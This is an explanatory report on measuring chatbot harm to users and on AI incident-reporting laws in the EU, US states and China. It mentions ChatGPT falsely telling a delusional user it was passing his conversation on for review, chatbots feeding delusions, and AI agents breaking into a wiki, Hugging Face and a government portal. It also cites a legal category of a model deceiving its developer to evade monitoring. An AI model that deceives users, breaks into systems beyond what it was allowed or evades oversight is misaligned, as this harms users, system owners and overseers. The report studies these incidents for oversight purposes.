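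A larger problem is that conversations contain little evidence of what happens afterwards. The last two rows of the table count only users who mentioned the harm in the same conversation, for instance by writing that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. A boy who lets a chatbot write his break-up message and regrets it a month later is unlikely to go back and say so. Most of the users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no regret to express. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably lower bounds.

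Even a full transcript is poor evidence of a user's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. To find out what happened to its users, the company has to ask them or somebody who knows them.

### Following people instead of conversations

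The cheapest way to hear about harm is to let users, parents and doctors report it. But the company should first check that the reports reach someone. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered only one of the group's 20 reports of harmful content. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes a man whose delusions ChatGPT had fed for nearly a month. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this, ChatGPT falsely said it was passing the conversation on for review. The company could test its reporting channel by filing a few fake reports every week and timing the replies.

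Surveys can reach people who would never file a report, but participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues ran said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys in an app unless they are unhappy. An outside body should instead put the same questions to a random sample of teenagers every year, including non-users. If the share with nobody to confide in rises from 10% to 14% among users and from 10% to 13% among non-users, most of the increase among users probably has a cause other than the product.

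*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes a more ambitious system. Clinicians would file a short report whenever they suspected a chatbot had contributed to a patient's illness. Patients could agree to donate their conversations, and researchers would link those conversations to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. In shorter studies, participants would report how certain they felt after a conversation and how strongly they wanted to keep chatting. Researchers could also ask participants how they slept that night.

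A cohort like this could show whether a teenager's conversations with the chatbot got worse before the teenager's condition did. To include ordinary users as well as patients, researchers would have to recruit through both schools and clinics. Parents usually have to consent to a child taking part in research, and a girl who tells the chatbot things she hides from her parents may not want them to hear about the study. Researchers could therefore lose many of the teenagers they most need to study.

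### Looking for signals

Once reports arrive, somebody has to decide which patterns to investigate. Drug regulators often use the proportional reporting ratio, because they can calculate it without knowing how many people take a drug. The ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a given problem, divided by the same share for other drugs.

Suppose a regulator has received 300 reports about the companion chatbot, 30 of which mention delusions, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, 40 of which mention delusions.

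(30 ÷ 300) ÷ (40 ÷ 2,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

Chance could have moved the ratio because the numbers are so small, but the margin of error runs from about 3 to 8. The chatbot easily meets a common rule of thumb for medicines, which is to look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The ratio compares reports with other reports, not with users, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean that the chatbot's users are five times as likely to become delusional. If the chatbot caused ten times as much of every problem as its rivals, each problem would make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, and the ratio would be 1. Unrelated complaints can also inflate the ratio. If half the reports about other chatbots concerned billing and the companion chatbot were free, it would be fairer to leave the billing reports out. Delusions would then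 account for 40 of the other chatbots' remaining 1,000 reports, or 4%, and the ratio would fall to 2.5.

Press coverage can create a signal by itself. Suppose a television programme features a boy who became delusional while using the companion chatbot, and 24 families then report similar cases that they would not otherwise have reported. Without those reports, the figures would have been 6 out of 276, or 2.2%, and the ratio would have been 1.1. The 24 cases may all be real, but nothing similar prompted families whose children used other chatbots to report theirs.

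Coverage can also hide a signal. If the programme had been about a rival chatbot and had prompted 160 extra reports about it, the share for other chatbots would have risen to 200 out of 2,160, or 9.3%. The companion chatbot's ratio would have dropped from 5 to 1.1, although nothing about the companion chatbot had changed.

The regulator should therefore recalculate the ratio using only reports filed before the television programme aired. It can also check whether the extra reports describe recent or old events, since a burst of old cases suggests that people have become more willing to report. Hospital admissions for psychosis are a useful second source because television coverage affects them much less.

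### Testing for cause

A signal doesn't show that the chatbot caused the delusions, since teenagers who are becoming ill may be drawn to it. The company can test this better than anyone else because it can change the product for a random selection of its users. Delusions are too rare for a test of ordinary size to detect an effect on them, as the previous section explained for other severe outcomes. But the company could test whether the change affects something more common that might contribute to delusions, such as lost sleep.

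Suppose a company has improved its chatbot's memory. It could first release the feature to 20,000 randomly chosen users and, after a month, compare them with 20,000 users still waiting for it. If 12% of those with the feature and 10% of those without it chat after midnight on school nights, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, and the new memory is the likely cause.

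The company has to compare everyone it assigned to each group, including users who turned the memory off. Users who keep it on may be lonelier to begin with, so comparing only them would reintroduce confounding. If half the first group turned the memory off at once and the feature had no effect on them, the increase among the rest would be about 4 points.

A staged release usually ends within weeks, when everybody has the feature. To study slower effects, such as on friendships, the company could withhold the memory feature from a small random group for a year. It would be wrong to do this with a safety feature that clearly works. But for many safety features, nobody knows whether they work, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that some could backfire. When a chatbot abruptly refuses to continue a conversation about suicide, for example, the effect might resemble that of a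 therapist walking out of the room.

Such a test must also measure what happens to users. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies with and without a feature that helps it recognise risks that emerge over several messages. In everyday chats, the replies were broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference. This suggests that the feature doesn't make everyday chats worse, but it doesn't show whether people in distress fared better.

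Companies often replace a model for all their users at once, so monitors can only compare the weeks before and after. If the change came in the first week of September, chatting after midnight might fall because school had started. It would help to compare the chatbot with a similar one that didn't change that week, or to leave a random group of users on the old model.

Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They don't attribute the rise to the models, because different kinds of people may have started to leave ratings. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on an older model, the researchers could have checked whether the new models contributed to the rise.

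### Deciding in advance who acts

Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues complained that it was often unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found something odd. The company should write its plan before it has any results, while nobody yet knows which product launch a finding would delay. For the companion chatbot, it might look like this:

| Finding | Action | Who decides | Deadline |
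|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3% of sampled replies about self-harm are unsafe | Go back to the previous model | Head of safety, without the product team's approval | 2 days |
| Proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 for delusions | Review each case | Outside doctors | 2 weeks |
| A new feature raises use after midnight by over 1 point | Switch it off at night | Head of product | Before wider release |
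| A user seems to be in immediate danger | Call the emergency services | Trained reviewer on duty | 1 hour |

The thresholds should allow for chance. Suppose that normally 2% of replies about self-harm are unsafe, and the company grades a random 2,000 of them each week. It would find 40 unsafe replies in an average week, but more in some weeks. A threshold of 2.5%, or 50 replies, would cause three or four false alarms a year, while a threshold of 3%, or 60 replies, would cause about one a decade.

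With the higher threshold, the company would still have about a 99% chance of noticing in the first week if a new model doubled the true rate to 4%. A smaller rise, to 2.5%, would typically take a couple of months to trigger the alarm. The company can detect small rises sooner by grading more replies, or by adding a second rule that triggers the alarm after several slightly high weeks in a row.

### False alarms when events are rare

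The last row of the plan is the hardest to carry out because the company has to find the users who are in danger. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its million weekly users is in an acute crisis. Suppose also that its classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, flags 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
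| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flagged users are in crisis. Even if the company cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, slightly more than half of the flags would still be wrong. If each of the 10,890 flags takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 26 people checking them full time.

A second classifier could filter the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. If it kept 90% of the real crises and 5% of the false alarms, staff would have about 1,310 conversations to check, 62% of them real. But the two classifiers together would miss 190 users in crisis, compared with 100 with the first alone. This calculation assumes that the classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use similar models.

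If the company published the number of flagged users as the number in crisis, its figure would be almost 11 times too high. It could subtract the false alarms it expects, but it would have to know their rate very precisely. If the rate were 1.05% instead of 1%, there would be about 500 more false alarms, which is half the number of users in crisis. The company would get a better estimate of how many flagged users are in crisis by having clinicians grade a random sample of them.

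That sample wouldn't reveal the crises the classifier missed. Only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged users is in crisis, so checking 2,000 of them would probably find none. The company would need another source, such as hospital reports, to learn about these crises.

Real classifiers make some odd mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage a monster could do. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and such conversations would be common on a companion chatbot.

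Some events are so rare that even a large sample contains only a handful. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations. If a sample of the same size from another week had ten, the difference could easily be due to chance.

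### Metrics that people learn to satisfy

A measure often stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the company promises that 95% of replies to suicidal users will include a crisis line number. It could most easily keep the promise by adding the number to every reply. It would then reach 100% even if the message made some users hide their distress, as happened with one person in the interviews described earlier.

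User ratings can be just as misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make it more harmful while its satisfaction figures improved.

Fixed sets of test conversations become less reliable over time too, because developers may train their models on them. The company can protect a test by keeping some of the conversations secret and replacing them regularly. It can also pair each measure with another that would get worse if somebody cheated on the first. For the crisis line, it could count how many users carry on talking after they see the phone number, and later ask a sample of them whether they got help.

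### Intrusion on users

A monitoring programme can measure how often a chatbot replies badly without knowing who the users are, but helping a particular user usually requires knowing who they are, which makes this the most intrusive part of monitoring. According to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, OpenAI sends the conversations of users who seem to intend to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can block accounts, and the company may involve the police.

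Such a system could harm teenagers more than adults, because the obvious people to alert are their parents. If the companion chatbot alerted the parents of every flagged user, 9,990 families a week would receive a false alarm. In some of the real crises, the teenager would be afraid of a parent, and alerting that parent could be dangerous. A trained person should therefore check each flag before anyone outside the company hears about it, even though this takes time.

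The company can limit the intrusion by separating the staff who measure rates from the reviewers on duty. The staff who measure rates would see conversations with names and account details removed. Only the reviewers could identify a user, and the company would log each time they did. It should also explain this arrangement to users in plain language before they start to confide in the chatbot.

### Warnings that came to nothing

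Finding a problem doesn't help if nobody acts in time. OpenAI has been criticised more than once for failing to act in time, though the cases differ in how much the company knew.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress, Khaleej Times reports. A study by OpenAI and MIT researchers led to the idea of suggesting a break during very long sessions. According to an excerpt of the same article on the MIT Media Lab's website, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts about the study may have been reasonable, but a reminder to take a break was easy enough to try anyway.

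Adler analysed over a million words of the delusional man's conversations and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. This shows that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not that anyone there saw a flag at the time.

In another case, staff did see the warning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, a user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as red flags, but management decided not to contact the police. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia.

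Even in hindsight, it's hard to judge whether OpenAI should have called the police, because many people write about violence and nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations it flagged that led to no violence. If only 1 in 10,000 such users went on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 9,999 people who weren't going to attack anyone. Although the decision would still have been hard with a written threshold, outsiders could have judged whether the company followed its own rule and whether the rule was sensible.

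Some delays are due to a lack of staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

### Who should do the monitoring

Companies, regulators and independent researchers can each do things that the others can't.

| | Company | Regulator | Independent researchers |
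|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Has nearly all of them | Has to request or subpoena them | Depend on donations or the company's help |
| Experiments on the product | Can run them at any time | Would have to order them | Need the company's help |
| Life outside the chatbot | Knows little about it | May have access to health and school records | Can follow people who consent |
| Power to change the product | Complete | Depends on the law | None |
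| Main weakness | Conflict of interest | Too few staff and little data | Too little money and data |

Companies are in the best position to monitor their products, but they are also judging their own work. In October 2026 the children's group Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version of the chatbot with extra safeguards. The group found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the promised safeguards didn't work as described. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this failure, and notes that OpenAI had just released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

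Only OpenAI has the data to show how often these safeguards fail for real teenagers. Campaign groups also have their own reasons to find problems, so ideally outsiders would grade a random sample of real conversations.

Regulators can force a company to hand over information. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports that a group of US states is investigating OpenAI and has subpoenaed it. A subpoena can produce internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see, but regulators tend to send one after people believe harm has happened.

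Regularly asking companies for simple figures would help governments find problems sooner. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start with facts such as how many people use a product and what they use it for. For the companion chatbot, a regulator could ask each quarter for the number of users by age and the hours they spend on it. Those figures would give outside researchers a denominator for calculating rates of harm without exposing any conversations.

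The regulator also has to know which company to ask. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the app's developer knows the users' ages and has their conversations. The company that hosts the model also processes them, but may have promised not to look at the text. If the developer has downloaded a free model and runs it on its own computers, only the developer has any data.

Independent researchers have usually had to choose between company reports, which often cover the questions the company chose, and public collections of chats, which contain more casual use than is typical. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of an alternative, in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, Anthropic ran them through Clio, and the teams analysed the results independently.

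Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. For METR, Anthropic chose a period that included a new model's release, so the researchers could compare how people used Claude before and after the release. The studies included no data from business customers.

The pilot is an improvement because outsiders could ask questions that Anthropic might not have chosen. But the company picked the partners, paid for the analysis, reviewed every group of conversations before sharing it, and could end the programme at any time. The researchers saw only summaries, so they couldn't check whether the models had sorted the conversations correctly or find out what happened to any of the users.

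For the companion chatbot, it would be sensible for the company to analyse its logs and run the experiments, and for outside clinicians to grade a random sample of conversations. A university could run the yearly survey and the cohort study, using public money or a levy on all chatbot companies, so that no single company could stop the work by withdrawing its funding. The regulator would collect the adverse event reports, approve the thresholds, and have the power to enforce them if the company missed a deadline.

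## What companies must report and what they disclose

Companies hold most of the data that researchers lack, such as how many teenagers use a chatbot and how often it replies badly in ordinary use. The reporting laws in force in December 2026 will reveal little of this data. Most require a company to describe a severe incident to a government office, but few require it to report how many people used the product.

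| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violation of fundamental rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
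| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, some injuries, or dangerous deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new state office | No duty to publish the reports |
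| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Nothing; they report a yearly total | Yearly from July 2027 | State suicide prevention office | The data, on the office's website |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is strictest about "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider, usually the company that develops the system, must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if somebody died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

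These reports are unlikely to arrive before the end of 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment delayed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty presumably applies to nobody until those rules take effect. Systems already on the market by those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

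Once it applies, Article 73 could reveal harms that don't make the news. For example, unlawful discrimination by a credit-scoring model would probably count as a serious incident, because the definition includes violations of fundamental rights. But the provider can report the discrimination only if it finds out about it.

Article 72 is meant to help with this by requiring providers to monitor their high-risk systems under a written plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. If the template required providers to count every decision as well as every failure, authorities could calculate error rates for hiring software and credit scoring, which nobody outside the companies can do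 now.

Injuries from AI medical devices mostly fall outside Article 73 of the AI Act. Makers report these injuries under existing medical device law, and the only additional incidents the Act requires them to report are violations of fundamental rights.

Mumtaz and colleagues checked 480 past incidents for the monitoring that Article 72 describes, and found no public evidence of it in 77.1% of them. The duty did not yet apply and many of the incidents happened outside the EU, so this doesn't show that the companies broke the law. The researchers rated 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves as fully or partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Much of that gap is built into the method, because they judged compliance partly by who had detected the incident.

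One part of the amendment, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. If a system could foreseeably produce such images, its provider needs safeguards, including ways to correct "observed or reported misuse". The company behind a product like Grok therefore has a reason to track misuse, but the ban doesn't require it to publish what it finds.

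### The most capable models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Since August 2025, their makers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the office has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and artificialintelligenceact.eu has the text. A company that signs it promises a first report within:

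- two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health

It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55.

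These reports should be much more useful than news stories for working out why something went wrong, because they must include the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Richards and colleagues found this technical detail missing from the AI Incident Database. The code tells companies to look for incidents in police reports, social media and incident databases as well as in their own logs.

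The reports will be much less useful for estimating rates, because the code's required information includes related patterns, such as data on near misses, but not the number of people who used the model. Outsiders won't see these reports, because the code only requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on each model.

The first cases show that companies and regulators are still working out which incidents must be reported. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late. OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's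 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that companies had to report the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not have to report future incidents.

The AI Office can also question companies without waiting for them to report. It sent its first formal requests to model makers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays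 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the lab incidents at issue.

For products like ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the chatbot, the amended Act lets the AI Office order access to the system, send in outside auditors and make the company keep data. The Office could use these powers to check a harm rate the company had calculated. But it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so independent researchers wouldn't automatically get the data.

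Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already provides one useful denominator by requiring online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. To comply, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million. The figure doesn't show how old those users were or what they asked.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

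- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would not meet that definition. The law may give early warning of a disaster, particularly through its rule on deception, but a year without reports would not be evidence that chatbots are safe for their users.

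Starting in 2027, New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. An earlier version would have covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 243 addresses the harms that worry parents much more directly. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a published protocol for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, operators must also report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and the state will post the data online.

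The referral totals will be a rare public data series on chatbots and mental health, but they will be easy to misread without the number of users. A rise could come from more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. The totals also leave out the worst failures, in which the chatbot misses a crisis and makes no referral, so an operator could lower its total by making its detector worse.

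California could fix much of this by asking companies for two more figures that wouldn't identify anyone: the number of users in each age group, and the share of replies about self-harm in a random sample that clinicians grade as unsafe.

### China's rules on humanlike chatbots

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. When a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm, the draft would require a staff member to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final rules may differ.

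The draft also requires a safety assessment when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would have to cover the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, how the company identifies those at high risk, and how often staff intervene. With these figures, a regulator could calculate how often crises occur per user, which it could not do with California's total alone. But the report would go to the authorities and not the public. The duty to contact guardians also carries the risks of intrusion and false alarms described in the previous section.

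### Two test cases

Suppose a 15-year-old needs hospital treatment for self-harm after talking to a companion chatbot every night for five months. In a separate case, an AI agent that a company is testing breaks into a government portal and copies files that contain no personal data, and nobody gets hurt. The table assumes that each incident happens somewhere the rule applies.

| Rule | The teenager | The portal |
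|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No, because companion chatbots aren't normally high-risk | No, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Yes, within 15 days, if the model's maker suspects a link | Probably within 5 days under the code, but less clear under the Act |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a dangerous way |
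| SB 243 | Only as part of the yearly total, and only if the chatbot made a referral | No |
| China's draft rules | Staff would contact a guardian if the teenager mentioned self-harm explicitly | No |

Article 55 is the only rule that could produce a description of what happened in the teenager's case, and it may well not do so. The time limit for reporting starts when the model's maker learns that its model was involved. A hospital is unlikely to ask about chatbots, and parents who find the conversations would probably complain to the company behind the app. If that company uses somebody else's model, the complaint may never reach the model's maker, which is the company that has to report. The code is meant to address this by having model makers tell app developers and users how to report incidents.

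Even a company that knows about the case has to decide whether its model probably contributed. Many teenagers harm themselves without using a chatbot, so the company could honestly conclude that the link was too weak to report. Two companies with identical products could therefore file very different numbers of reports.

The portal case resembles the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had recorded that breach by 12 August 2026, so if the code had covered it, the first report would have been due by 17 August, 25 days before staff at Services Australia saw OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and the code's section on incident reporting doesn't require a company to warn the owner of a system its agent has broken into.

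The owner may also have to report the incident. If a breach exposes personal data in the EU, the organisation responsible for the data normally has to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it. It can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, so for incidents involving agents, a duty to warn the victim would probably help more than another duty to inform a regulator.

### Orders, voluntary reports and audits

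The FTC has asked some of the most relevant questions using a power separate from these laws. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The companies' answers to the FTC could show which of them track harm and how they define it, but the public may have to wait years for the findings. In an earlier study of social media and video streaming companies, the FTC sent its orders in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The FTC would also have to ask again to show whether a product is getting safer.

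Companies' voluntary reports come out faster than mandatory ones and sometimes contain better data. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI chose to publish figures on suicidal users. But a company can change its definitions or stop publishing, and one that publishes risks bad headlines, such as those about a million suicidal users a week, that rivals avoid by publishing nothing. A rule requiring the same figures from every large chatbot company would remove that disadvantage.

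The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor could check a company's count of harmful replies only if the company keeps one, so the accord will supply data on harm only if the standards require companies to collect it and somebody publishes the results.

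Congress is considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up government evaluations of models, which would mostly measure what a model can do rather than what happens to its users. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could reveal more about harm by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see records of real incidents. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and the resulting lawsuits could reveal internal documents.

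### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). In mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents. In voluntary reporting, organisations and professionals may report under official guidelines. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdogs, and the AI Incident Database relies on it.

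CSET argues for combining voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting because each has gaps. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Mandatory reporting gives more consistent data, but only on the incidents that lawmakers thought to include, and citizens can report only the incidents they see. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents, as investigators do after a plane crash.

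Combining sources can also help estimate how many cases no source recorded. Suppose a company reports 40 cases of serious self-harm linked to its chatbot, doctors report 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The company knew about 12 of the doctors' 30 cases, or 40%. If it also knew about 40% of all cases, the total would be 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different cases, so another 42 would be missing from both.

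This method, known as capture-recapture, works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. But a dramatic case is more likely to reach both the company and a doctor, which would make the estimate too low. The two lists also need enough detail to match cases between them, which anonymised totals like California's wouldn't provide.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much reporting to make mandatory. Some would require reports only of serious harm, as the EU does, while others would require reports of every incident and near miss. A broad requirement could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time, but it would also produce more reports to review. If 1 million people a year each had one minor complaint and each report took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 100 full-time staff.

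McGregor blames fear of lawsuits for companies' failure to share incident records, and the same fear could make the reports they file less frank. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may reassure companies about the regulator, but a claimant who obtains a report could still use the facts in it.

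Aviation has gone further. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. US law also keeps crash investigators' official reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's analysis of an incident out of lawsuits but still let a family use the chat logs in court. The company's engineers could then write honestly about what went wrong.

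Protection from lawsuits would not help with companies that avoid looking for harm. Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never checks its chatbot's replies has little to report. Regulators could require companies to grade a random sample of conversations, and could punish late or missing reports without treating a high number of reports as a fault.

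Near misses may be the easiest incidents for companies to start reporting, because nobody has been hurt and usually nobody has grounds to sue. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.
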